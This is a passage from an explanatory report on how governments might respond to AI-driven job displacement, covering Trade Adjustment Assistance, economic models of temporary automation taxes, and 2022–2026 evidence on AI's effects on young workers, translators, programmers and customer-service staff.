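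The programme more than paid for itself. For each eligible worker, the government spent about $2,970 on payments and $149 on administration, and gained $10,818, slightly over half of it from lower spending on unemployment benefits and the rest from extra tax revenue. TAA workers could draw unemployment benefits for far longer than the usual six months, so a programme for ordinary claimants would save less, though the extra tax revenue alone would probably still cover the cost.

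Wage insurance did not help people who would have stayed out of work without it. About a fifth of workers just under 50 had no job at any time in the four years, and eligibility did not change that share. The main estimates also come from firms whose workers were especially likely to use the programme. With samples chosen in other ways, the estimated earnings gain ranges from about $12,000 to $22,000.

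Nobody knows whether the results would hold on a national scale. Fewer than 0.3% of new unemployment claimants were eligible, too few to affect anyone else's chances of finding work. If millions were eligible, some would take jobs that other unemployed people would have got, and employers might offer lower wages, knowing the government would make up part of the difference. Earlier schemes in Canada and Germany had little measurable effect, perhaps because their rules were stricter. Canada's required a full-time job within 26 weeks, and Germany's required workers to apply before starting the new job.

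### Who the programme missed

Between 2004 and 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Leibenluft compares these figures with the loss of as many as 2 million jobs to Chinese imports. This understates coverage because it compares a yearly figure with a multi-year total. Spread over 1999 to 2011, a loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs is 170,000 to 200,000 a year.

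Even so, many people went without help. The 130,000 included workers displaced by imports from other countries and by factories moving abroad. Only about half of eligible workers took up any substantial service, and in a survey of workers eligible for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), barely half knew about wage insurance. Workers hurt by Chinese competition turned to disability benefits more often than to TAA. In 2021, its last full year, TAA spent $441 million on 21,286 participants.

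The shortfall may also have weakened the political bargain. Leibenluft cites Yotam Margalit's finding that, in the 2004 election, voters punished the governing party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses, especially where officials had turned down many TAA applicants. Other researchers found fewer requests for tariff protection in counties with more successful TAA petitions. These are correlations, but they matter for the cost-benefit argument because, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (2013), TAA's benefits could exceed its costs if it made trade agreements even modestly easier to pass.

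### Proving what took the job

A TAA petition had to come from a group of at least three workers, or from their employer, union or state job centre, and it covered everyone laid off from the plant. It had to show either that the jobs had moved abroad or that competing imports had increased (Collins 2012, *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers*). Investigators could demand confidential company records, but they still had to judge how much of a layoff was due to imports and how much to new machinery or weak demand.

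Investigators often disagreed about which petitions to approve. About four-fifths of the workers in Hyman's study had investigators who approved between 20% and 80% of the cases they handled. Petitions from employers were also 22 percentage points more likely to succeed than petitions from state job centres, perhaps because employers had better evidence. Hyman estimates that a worker who missed out on help because the investigator wasn't lenient lost about $50,000 over ten years. Even successful applicants often waited months or years between losing their jobs and receiving help.

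It would probably be harder to prove that AI had taken a job than that imports had. Customs officials record imports, but nobody keeps a comparable record of the work that software does inside a company. An employer that cuts 200 jobs after buying an AI system may also have lost customers or hired too many people two years earlier, and it may have its own reasons to prefer one explanation. The employer may not even use AI. If a translation agency closes because its clients now use a chatbot, its staff have lost their jobs to AI, but an investigator would find none at the agency. And if a company stops replacing people who leave, there is no layoff to investigate.

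A government could avoid most of these disputes by presuming the cause of a layoff. The Century Foundation has proposed extending TAA to automation, with the Labor Department keeping a list of affected occupations. Workers would still have to give some information about their own layoff. Using a list is quicker than investigating, but the list would include some people displaced for other reasons and leave out some displaced by automation until officials updated it.

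The alternative is to help all displaced workers, whatever the cause. In 1973 Richard Nixon proposed replacing TAA with better unemployment benefits for everyone. Leibenluft favours making most help for AI displacement universal, partly because it would be perverse to give a well-paid professional displaced by AI much more than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. Universal help costs more, and it loses the political advantage of compensating people for a particular policy. But TAA's administrators spent so much effort screening out ineligible workers that they often failed to help those who qualified.

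### Small sums for places

TAA did even less for towns. The Community Adjustment and Investment Program, created in 1993 for counties that lost jobs to trade with Mexico and Canada, received less than $45 million in all. That sum would have served about 1,700 workers at the roughly $27,000 per participant that TAA spent between 2009 and 2022. Officials took more than three years to write the program's rules and begin paying out money. In 2001 congressional auditors examined six communities that had lost many jobs to imports and judged the available help "limited, targeted, and short-term".

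The Senate passed a larger community programme in 2002, but negotiators removed it from the final bill. Congress enacted a version in 2009 and had repealed it by 2012, on the grounds that it duplicated another federal agency's work. Leibenluft concludes that these programmes were too small to evaluate properly, so they provide little evidence of whether a serious effort would have worked.

Hyman found that in areas with high unemployment, TAA made displaced workers about 20 percentage points more likely to take a job in another commuting zone. Relocation and job-search grants made up less than 0.1% of TAA spending, so these workers seem to have moved mainly because training opened up jobs elsewhere. Wage insurance got people back to work sooner without making them more likely to leave. Hyman, Kovak and Leive suggest governments could target it at areas with many displaced workers.

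## Should a fast transition be slowed? Economic models since 2018

A common rule in economics is to let new products and machines spread, then compensate the people who lose from them. Trade Adjustment Assistance followed this rule but compensated few of those people. Economists have therefore asked whether a government that compensates workers badly should slow the change that displaces them. Most of their models support a modest, temporary tax on new technology, but the case for holding back the technology itself is much weaker.

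### The case for letting technology spread

Suppose a new machine makes some people $100 million a year better off and others $40 million a year worse off. If the government takes $40 million a year from the winners and gives it to the losers, nobody is worse off and the winners keep $60 million. Banning the machine would also protect the losers, but the winners would lose that $60 million. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees made a general version of this argument in 1971, concluding that a government with good enough taxes and transfers should use them to redistribute income and leave production alone.

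*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) confirms that the best tax on new technology is zero if officials can tell who lost income because of the technology and can pay those people without encouraging others to work less. These are strong conditions, and the paper cites American estimates that government transfers rose by only about ten cents for every dollar of pay lost to imports, with less than one cent coming from Trade Adjustment Assistance.

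### Why some transitions take a generation

Compensation matters less if displaced workers can quickly move into the jobs that new technology creates. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) argue in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* that how quickly they move depends on how much the new jobs resemble the old ones. In their model, an innovation raises pay in the occupations that use it. If older workers' skills carry over, many of them move at once and the pay gap stays small. If the skills are too different, older workers stay where they are and the gap widens. Young people then have a strong reason to learn the new skills, but the workforce changes only as fast as they replace the people who retire.

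The evidence comes from American men in two periods. After 1900, electricity and assembly lines increased demand for factory occupations, and employment in them grew quickly among both older and younger men. After 1980, computers raised pay within a decade in the occupations that used them most, but employment there did not rise relative to other occupations until after 2000. That increase was 124% larger for men aged 16 to 29 than for older men, compared with a 21% difference in the earlier period. The tasks in computer-intensive occupations also differed more from those in the rest of the economy than factory tasks had.

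General obstacles to moving probably do not explain the slower adjustment after 1980, because they were likely worse in 1900, when many new factory workers had to leave the countryside. But Adão and colleagues had no detailed data on tasks in 1900 and assumed that occupations ranked much as they did around 1980. They also studied growing occupations, so their results provide little evidence about what happened to people whose jobs disappeared.

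Slow adjustment reduces the benefit of an innovation, because the gains arrive later and go mostly to future generations. In an earlier version of their paper, Adão and colleagues also warn that when adjustment is slow, extrapolating from the early years can understate the eventual gains, because the young have barely begun to adapt.

### A temporary tax on new technology

Slowing adoption gives workers more time to move or retire, but it delays cheaper production. Lehr and Restrepo weigh these effects in a model where a new technology lowers pay in some jobs and raises it in the others. Workers in the affected jobs can move only when an opportunity comes up. The best tax on the technology in year *t* satisfies

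$$\tau_t=\sum_x \frac{\ell_{x,t}\,w_{x,t}}{m_t}\left(\frac{\chi_{x,t}}{\bar\chi_t}-1\right)\left(-\frac{\partial \ln w_{x,t}}{\partial \ln k_t}\right)$$

Here $\ell_{x,t}w_{x,t}$ is the total pay of workers in job group *x*, and $m_t$ is spending on the technology. The middle term measures how much more an extra dollar is worth to those workers than to the average person, which depends on how far their consumption has fallen. The last term is the percentage by which their pay falls when use of the technology, $k_t$, rises by 1%. At the best tax rate, the output lost from a slightly higher tax equals the value of the income it would shift to displaced workers.

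Suppose that workers in the affected jobs earn five times what firms spend on the machines, that an extra dollar is worth 20% more to them than to the average person, and that 1% more machines would cut their pay by 0.1%. Their losses then add 5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 10 percentage points, to the best tax rate. The best rate rises further because the tax also takes income from workers who gain from the technology and need the money less. As workers leave the affected jobs, $\ell_{x,t}$ shrinks and the tax falls towards zero.

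Lehr and Restrepo applied the formula to the automation of routine American jobs after 1985. People in those jobs had 16% slower wage growth by 2007 than similar workers, which implies that only about 2.7% a year moved to unaffected work. At that rate, half would still be in routine jobs after 26 years, or after about 15 years if younger workers also replaced 2% of them each year.

The recommended tax on automation technology in 1985–95 is 7.5% to 10% in the paper's introduction and 7% to 16% in its detailed results, depending on how well workers can borrow and share risks. The lowest of these taxes falls to 2.5% by 2010. The tax improves displaced workers' welfare by the equivalent of 2% to 4% of their consumption, enough to turn their loss into a gain. It reduces other workers' 8% gain by 1 to 2 percentage points.

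If workers can save, the best policy is a tax that holds back almost all automation for the first four or five years, giving them time to prepare. This is equivalent to announcing the technology and delaying its use, similar to the eleven years' notice German miners had of the final closures. But if higher pay in the old jobs discourages people from leaving, the tax should end sooner.

Taxing automation also differs greatly from slowing invention. A small tax delays only the uses of a machine that were barely worth adopting, so it reduces output only slightly at first, and it raises money that the government can give back. Slower invention makes every use of the machine more expensive and raises no revenue. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that halving the speed of progress in automating routine jobs would have reduced overall welfare by 0.42%, even with no tax on automation.

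### Workers who cannot borrow

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the tax sacrifices some output to help displaced workers. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that slowing automation can make the economy more efficient even if the government does not care about inequality. Displaced workers' incomes usually fall and then partly recover. These workers would like to borrow against the recovery, but banks rarely lend much to people without a job.

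Suppose more automation would cut a displaced worker's pay by $100 this year and raise it by $110 next year, after a move to a growing occupation. At an interest rate of 5% this is a small gain that a worker with savings would accept, but one who cannot borrow and is behind on the rent may need the $100 this year much more than the $110 next year. Firms discount future profits at the market interest rate when they choose investments, and no single firm considers how automation lowers pay across an occupation, so together they automate too quickly.

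When the model is fitted to American data since 1980, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level. The best policy lengthens this to 22 years with a tax that starts at about 5%, peaks near 7% after a decade and is close to zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% of consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%, for an overall gain of 0.20%. In a simpler version of the model, a government that also limits movement into the growing occupations can protect wages there, so no one has to lose.

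The size of the gain is uncertain. The 2022 draft by Beraja and Zorzi put it at 4%, twenty times the published figure. Both versions conclude that automation is too fast, but whether slowing it is worth the administrative costs may depend on which estimate is closer to the truth.

### Why the recommended taxes are small

Other economists start from lasting inequality instead of hardship during the transition. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) assume that the government already redistributes through income tax, so a tax on robots is useful only for its extra effect on wages before tax. According to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, they recommend a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, and only 0.03% to 0.11% on trade. They also show that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows.

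Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles reached a similar view in 2022 about how long a tax should last. In their model, workers already in routine jobs cannot easily leave them, but new workers can choose other occupations. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) summarises their result as an optimal robot tax that falls to zero as displaced generations retire and newcomers choose their work knowing about automation.

| Model | Main reason for a tax | Recommended rate | How long it lasts |
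|---|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo | Lost income during the transition | 7–16% at first | Lowest version is 2.5% after about 25 years |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers cannot borrow | 5–7% | Near zero by year 25 |
| Costinot and Werning | Lasting inequality | 1–3.7% | Long-term |

These tax rates would have changed the timing of past collapses only modestly. A 10% tax on power looms would have done little to save the handloom weavers once the machines had become much faster.

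### The same job losses over three years and fifteen

A hypothetical example compares the losses from a fast transition with those from a slower one. Machines eliminate 6,000 of a trade's 10,000 jobs in equal yearly steps, over either three years or fifteen. Each year 6% of the workers retire or quit, and employers replace them only if they need to. Of the displaced workers looking for a job, 60% find one each year and 10% give up for good, so one in seven never works again.

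| | Over 3 years | Over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs eliminated | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Workers laid off | 4,560 | 456 |
| Laid-off workers who never work again | about 650 | about 65 |
| The same, if crowding halves the fast case's re-employment rate | 1,140 | about 65 |
| Savings forgone by going slowly | – | $428 million |

On the slow path, attrition covers all the job cuts for the first nine years, and employers also hire 936 newcomers. If they filled those jobs with temporary staff, as AT&T could before a cutover, they would not need to lay off any permanent workers.

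The estimate of forgone savings assumes that each automated job saves $15,000 a year and discounts later savings by 5% a year. The slow path prevents about 4,100 layoffs. By Davis and von Wachter's estimates, a displaced worker who earned $50,000 a year would lose about $70,000 in total when unemployment is low and $140,000 when it is high. The slow path therefore prevents losses of about $286 million when unemployment is low and $572 million when it is high, which exceeds the forgone savings only when unemployment is high.

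The result also depends on how much money the machine saves. Delay is worthwhile if each automated job saves less than about $10,000 a year in good times, or $20,000 in bad times. Lehr and Restrepo assume that a dollar matters more to a displaced worker than to a shareholder or customer, which would raise these thresholds.

### Models of AI

Levy Yeyati applies the same reasoning to AI. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. If AI eventually automates a share $\bar\imath$ of jobs and κ measures the speed of adoption, displacement peaks at $\bar\imath\kappa/4$ of the workforce per year. If that share is 20%, raising κ from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the peak from 2% to 4% a year, although the same number of jobs is automated in the end. With faster adoption, more people wait for retraining, pay falls in the jobs they hope to enter, and some give up work permanently.

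In this model, the best speed for the transition is lower than the market's speed, but it rises as retraining improves. A government that can retrain people quickly therefore has less reason to slow the transition. The basic version of the model omits the extra demand for workers that AI's productivity gains would create, so it overstates the harm from a fast transition.

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm that replaces its workers saves their wages, but those workers then buy less from every firm. With *N* firms, each bears only 1/*N* of the demand lost through its own automation and ignores the rest (nine-tenths, if there are ten firms). The paper proposes a tax equal to the ignored part. If workers find new jobs, the tax should shrink and eventually disappear.

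A different approach limits speed directly. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who does not know how dangerous a technology is and must learn about the danger as firms expand its use. In their model, the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping the yearly increase in use and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. Their argument covers harm to society in general, so it does not show that job losses alone would justify a cap.

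Asriyan (2026) gives a reason for caution about any intervention. When machines take over junior work, people earn less early in their careers and more later. Fewer people then choose careers that depend on experience, so experienced workers become scarce. This can leave people worse off in the long run, but no policy can prevent it without hurting someone. Today's senior staff, for example, would lose the higher pay that scarcity brings.

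### Objections to slowing adoption

The practical difficulty is deciding what to tax. An automated checkout is easy to identify, and the Swiss canton of Geneva has considered taxing shops that install them. Beraja and Zorzi concede that AI software is harder to identify, since the same program may replace one employee and help another. *The AI Layoff Trap* argues that even an imprecise tax helps. In its model, the damage grows with the square of the gap between a firm's costs and society's, so closing half the gap removes three-quarters of the damage. This argument applies to a tax set at the wrong rate, but not to a tax on the wrong software, which could still do harm. Beraja and Zorzi suggest instead requiring firms that automate to pay severance. This would avoid having to define AI, though it might make firms more reluctant to hire.

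Firms might also move abroad. *Position* (2026) favours taxing the tokens, or small pieces of text, that AI models process. It accepts evidence that innovative firms tend to move to countries with lower taxes, but says the design of the tax matters and cites an argument for taxing final consumption. Firms would find it harder to avoid a tax on what customers buy by moving abroad. However, if the tax exempts AI that businesses use in production, it will do little to slow the replacement of their workers.

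Delay harms consumers and workers whose pay would have risen. Watson makes this objection in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, written for the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, arguing that higher taxes can discourage investment that makes workers more productive. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue, however, that automating the tasks firms are only just willing to automate adds little to productivity but still displaces workers. If they are right, a small tax on automation would cost consumers little. Their argument would do little to justify a long delay to a technology that made many goods much cheaper.

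The best argument against slowing adoption is that good insurance could make a slowdown unnecessary. Lehr and Restrepo find that even the existing American safety net, which they estimate covers 17% of lost income, makes the best tax smaller and shorter-lived. Beraja and Zorzi object that insurance is expensive. To help displaced workers as much as the tax in their model does, the government would have to pay each worker an average of $19,116, or about $1.1 trillion in all. That is about 40 times the long-run cost of keeping Trade Adjustment Assistance at its 2022 budget.

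The comparison reflects how small that programme was as much as the cost of insuring workers properly. America's wage insurance for older workers displaced by trade more than paid for itself, but the scheme was too small to show how a much larger one would work. Beraja and Zorzi also note that language AI tends to affect better-paid people, who can borrow more easily, and this weakens their own case for slowing it. Germany's miners had both a slow closure and generous insurance, so their experience cannot show whether the insurance alone would have been enough.

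## How fast AI is displacing cognitive work, 2022–2026

The case for slowing AI depends partly on how fast it is taking jobs. By late 2026 there was no sign of widespread job losses in the United States or Denmark, which have some of the most detailed evidence. But American employers were hiring fewer young people in the occupations where AI is most useful, and the shortfall was growing.

### Capability, adoption and jobs

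AI can improve quickly without firms adopting it quickly, and firms can adopt it without cutting jobs. So far, AI's capabilities have changed faster than adoption or employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that AI's score on a software engineering test rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. Models have since come to score too high on several tests of that kind for those tests to measure further progress.

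Adoption is slower and harder to measure. Surveys cited in the same paper found that almost half of American workers had used AI, but fewer than a fifth of firms used it in any capacity, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Brookings, an American research institute. Both can be true because many employees use chatbots without waiting for their employer. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that about 40% of workers in exposed Danish occupations had used a chatbot at work even where their employer did not promote it, but only 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily.

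Jobs have changed least. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the Budget Lab at Yale found the share of workers in each occupation broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to Brookings, these shares have changed about as fast as they did after the arrival of commercial computers in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996.

This measure could easily miss the collapse of a small trade. Interpreters and translators are roughly one in 2,000 American workers, so if all of them changed occupations, the mix would change by only about 0.05 percentage points.

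### Young workers in exposed occupations

AI exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or speed up. Exposure does not by itself predict job loss, because AI can make work cheaper and so attract more customers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. They tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that used the payroll company ADP for the whole period.

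Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (89 jobs for every 100 in 2022, instead of 110). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

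An 11% fall over 43 months is about 3% a year, half the rate in Swiss watchmaking after 1970. But the two figures mean different things, because everyone aged 22 to 25 leaves the age group within four years, so the young workers of 2026 are almost entirely different people from those of 2022. Their number can fall without any layoffs, and that seems to be roughly what happened. Workers left exposed jobs less often than before, while a gap in hiring between more and less exposed jobs opened after 2022.

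Job losses were greatest in occupations where, judging by records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude, they hand tasks over to AI completely. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI as an assistant.

More recent figures from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, updated in October 2026, show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 is falling faster in the occupations most exposed to AI. Women's employment in these occupations fell by 5.4% over the past year, compared with an average of 4.5% a year since November 2022. For men the rates were 3.1% and 2.5%. But young women's employment in the least exposed occupations also fell, by 3.6%, after growing on average since 2022. For women, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations has therefore been growing more slowly, and something other than AI may also be holding back their employment.

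ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, and the results do not fully apply to the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 percentage points in the ADP records but only 2 in a large Census survey. The results were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differed mainly in education, health and public administration. The finding looks sound for private office work, but applying the 19% to all young Americans would be a mistake.

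Young people who miss out on jobs exposed to AI mostly seem to find other work. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. This held even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Young women also found other work when AT&T stopped hiring operators, though some of it paid less. The 2026 unemployment data do not show whether today's graduates are taking worse jobs.

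### Interest rates, over-hiring, remote work and education

Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues re-estimated the gap after adjusting for some of those differences. The table compares employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most and least exposed groups of occupations.

| Adjusted for | Gap by June 2026 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
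| Nothing | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

American interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Brookings cites a study by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI started to fall that year, before the release. This is good evidence that AI did not begin the decline. But the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and come down, and adjusting for rates does not change the result. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to rates before 2020, mostly in industries that make goods.

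Earlier over-hiring explains part of the pattern. Young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs rose 13 points relative to other jobs early in the pandemic, then lost all of that gain by November 2022. A correction for over-hiring should have ended there, but relative employment fell about 17 points further. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations gives similar results.

Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. A manager may hesitate to hire a beginner who needs colleagues' help if those colleagues work from home. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied that method as closely as they could to payroll records and still found a link with AI exposure. Fairlie and Wu found some link between graduates' unemployment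 in 2026 and remote work.

Adjusting for education changes the results the most. The pandemic disrupted recent graduates' schooling, so employers may want fewer of them regardless of AI. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for degrees may remove part of AI's real effect. The data cannot separate the two effects, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed group. Exposed jobs also did worse among occupations with few graduates, which the schooling explanation does not predict.

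With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, so it includes zero. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

### Danish firms that adopted AI

If AI were causing the fall in hiring, firms that use it should be hiring fewer young people than firms that do not. Humlum and Vestergaard could check this in Denmark because they linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and journalism.

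Difference-in-differences estimates for Denmark rule out effects of AI chatbots larger than 2% on earnings or hours up to December 2024. Young workers' share of employment had fallen in several exposed occupations, much as in America, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than elsewhere. Even on the most pessimistic reading of the estimates, these workplaces could explain only 0.14 percentage points of the roughly 0.6-point fall in that share. However, about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with AI initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written.

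This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early decline in hiring, but the data stop at the end of 2024, before companies could delegate long tasks to AI agents. The comparison could also miss jobs lost at firms that don't use AI, either because their clients do or because the firms have stopped hiring, expecting to need fewer people later. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that such spillovers should be small, though they rely on a model of how the labour market works.

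### Translators, writers, customer-service agents and programmers

Translation may be the occupation closest to a collapse, but it is one of the hardest to measure because so many translators are self-employed. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared areas of the United States with higher and lower use of Google Translate, and estimated that machine translation had prevented about 28,000 translation jobs from being created between 2010 and 2023. That is a large number for such a small occupation, but it was spread over thirteen years in which demand for translation was growing.

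AI has affected freelance work much faster. Ole Teutloff and colleagues estimated that demand for skills such as writing and translation on an online marketplace fell 20% to 50% below its expected trend after ChatGPT appeared, with the largest drops for short jobs. In a British survey by the Society of Authors in early 2024, more than a third of translators said they had already lost work to AI, though people who had lost work were probably more likely to answer.

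Translators' pay may fall well before their numbers do, as happened to the handloom weavers. Agencies often ask translators to correct a machine's draft at a lower rate per word than for a fresh translation, and those who accept the work still count as translators.

Xiang Hui and colleagues found that freelancers in exposed occupations such as copywriting won 2% fewer jobs a month on the marketplace Upwork after ChatGPT's release and earned 5.2% less. Another study found that advertisements for freelance writing fell 30% relative to those for manual work within eight months. Clients can stop commissioning articles without dismissing anyone, so these figures are a poor guide to how soon salaried writers will lose their jobs. They are also several years old, and the models have improved greatly since.

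Customer service employs far more people, about 2.8 million in the United States. In the payroll records, the number of customer service workers is falling among those up to about age 30 and rising among older ones. Some individual companies have made much deeper cuts. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI had helped the company cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. But Salesforce sells such AI, and Brookings warns that executives would rather credit AI for job cuts than admit they hired too many people. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents, but it began hiring people again in 2025 after service quality fell.

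The steepest decline in official job figures is in programming. The Washington Post reported in March 2025 that the number of Americans working as computer programmers had fallen by more than a quarter in two years. The drop is less dramatic than it looks, because official statistics reserve that title for people who mainly write code to someone else's design. The number of software developers, a much larger group who also do the designing, had barely changed, and some of the missing programmers may just have a new title. But the first version of the ADP study, in August 2025, found that employment among young developers had fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022.

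| Group | Period | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 22–25 in the two most exposed groups of occupations | 2022–26 | 3% |
| American software developers aged 22–25 | 2022–25 | about 8% |
| American computer programmers, all ages | 2023–25 | about 15% |
| Lancashire cotton workers | 1913–38 | 2% |
| Swiss watch workers | 1970–85 | 6% |
| British coal workers after the strike | 1985–93 | 19% |

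Only the job losses among programmers come near the pace of the British pit closures, and that figure covers a narrow job title over two years. The two rows for young workers cover an age group, while the historical rows cover whole industries.

### Why newcomers bear most of the cost

Employers who need fewer people can save money most easily by not hiring, because they pay no severance and keep the staff who know the business. Official US projections imply that more than a tenth of customer-service workers leave the occupation each year, so employers could shrink the occupation by 10% a year without laying anyone off.

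AI may also be better suited to beginners' work than to that of their seniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on knowledge people can learn from books and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. These are only correlations, and the one for young people disappears after adjusting for education.

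For incumbent workers, this resembles attrition and is much gentler than what happened to British miners. Newspapers protected their typesetters in the same way, by closing the trade to apprentices. Barreto and colleagues found a similar generational shift in regions exposed to cheap imports.

But a would-be apprentice in 1974 had not yet spent years learning to set type, whereas a computer-science graduate has already paid for the training. Starting work in a bad job market can also lower earnings for years. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues found that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned about 9% less at first and took around ten years to catch up.

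Having fewer beginners today could also mean having fewer experienced workers later. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) presents a model in which automating one occupation can lead firms to automate jobs further up the career ladder. For instance, financial analysts learn skills that financial managers need. If firms stop training analysts, managers may become scarce and expensive, which would give firms more reason to automate managers' work too. But young people in the model can choose different careers from the start, which spreads the gains from automation more evenly among workers with different skills.

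### What could make job losses speed up

A slowdown in hiring is easy to overlook because unemployment need not rise. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be affecting the American labour market in this way. Such a slowdown can also turn into layoffs quite suddenly.

A recession is the most likely cause. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that nearly 90% of the American jobs lost in routine occupations since the mid-1980s disappeared in or around recessions. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) goes further, stating that up to 90% of automation-related losses occur in a recession's first year. That figure seems to be a loose restatement of Jaimovich and Siu's, which counts all jobs lost in routine occupations, whether or not automation caused the loss.

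The explanation is plausible. Reorganising work disrupts production, which costs a firm less when sales are already low, and a firm that has to cut staff anyway will start with those it can replace. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found supporting evidence in job advertisements. Employers in American cities hit harder by the 2008–09 recession raised their skill requirements more and kept them higher for years.

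Critics doubt that technology caused so much of the job loss. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan pointed out that many routine jobs are in construction and manufacturing, which shrink in most recessions. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 countries and found that industries with more routine work had not recently been slower to regain their jobs. If machines were permanently replacing workers in each downturn, these industries should have been slower to regain jobs across the rich world.

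Even if the critics are right, job cuts that attrition could otherwise have absorbed would lead to layoffs in a recession, because fewer people quit then. Workers in both exposed and unexposed American jobs were already leaving less often in 2026 than in 2022, so employers can now cut fewer jobs through attrition.

AI could also spread faster than earlier machines. AT&T had to spend two or three years preparing each telephone exchange, whereas a software company can give thousands of customers a better model on the same day. Many of those customers might then no longer need workers in the same occupation. The job losses would resemble those from neighbouring factories closing, except that they would occur across a whole occupation and in many cities at once.

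### What could keep them slow

A company can get access to a model much faster than it can reorganise around one. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, employers in Denmark were still training staff, fitting AI into existing procedures and deciding who should check its output. Past technologies often took years or decades to show up in economic statistics because reorganising took so long.

Models may also fall short on much of the work in a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks on which AI matched or outperformed industry professionals nearly half of the time. Newer models would probably score higher, but the benchmark set out each task in advance, while workers often have to decide for themselves what needs doing.

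Such gaps make it hard to replace a whole team, but they protect individual jobs less. If a model can do most of a task and an experienced colleague can correct the rest, a team may need fewer people even though the model cannot do anyone's job by itself. The beginners who used to write the drafts would probably lose their jobs first.

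## Where AI-exposed jobs are and how easily their holders could move

If AI starts to displace workers faster, the harm will depend partly on where they live and what other work they can do. Coal and watchmaking collapsed in places with few other employers. Most jobs exposed to AI are in large, educated cities with many employers, which should make losing one less harmful. But AI could affect many related office occupations at once, so the jobs displaced workers would normally apply for might be disappearing too. And some places, mainly outsourcing cities in Asia, depend heavily on one kind of cognitive work.

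### How researchers map exposure

An exposure map combines the share of each occupation's tasks that AI could affect with the number of local people in that occupation. If AI could affect 60% of a clerk's tasks and 10% of a carpenter's, a town whose workers are half clerks and half carpenters has an average exposure of 35%. Some maps count only workers in jobs where AI could affect more than a set share of tasks, such as half.

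Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* estimates that AI could change at least half the tasks of 43% of workers in San Jose, but only 31% in Las Vegas. Average exposure is 35% in highly urban counties and 30% in rural ones. Earlier automation, by contrast, was most disruptive in small, less educated towns in the South and the industrial Midwest. The OECD (2024) found the same reversal across its member countries, and found that women and high-skilled workers are now more exposed as well.

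Exposure varies more between countries. Barreto and colleagues estimate that about 16% of workers are exposed in some OECD regions and more than 70% in others, and HRreview's *London named world's most AI-exposed jobs market* reports that London ranked highest. These estimates are based on what ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2022, could do, so they probably understate exposure to current systems.

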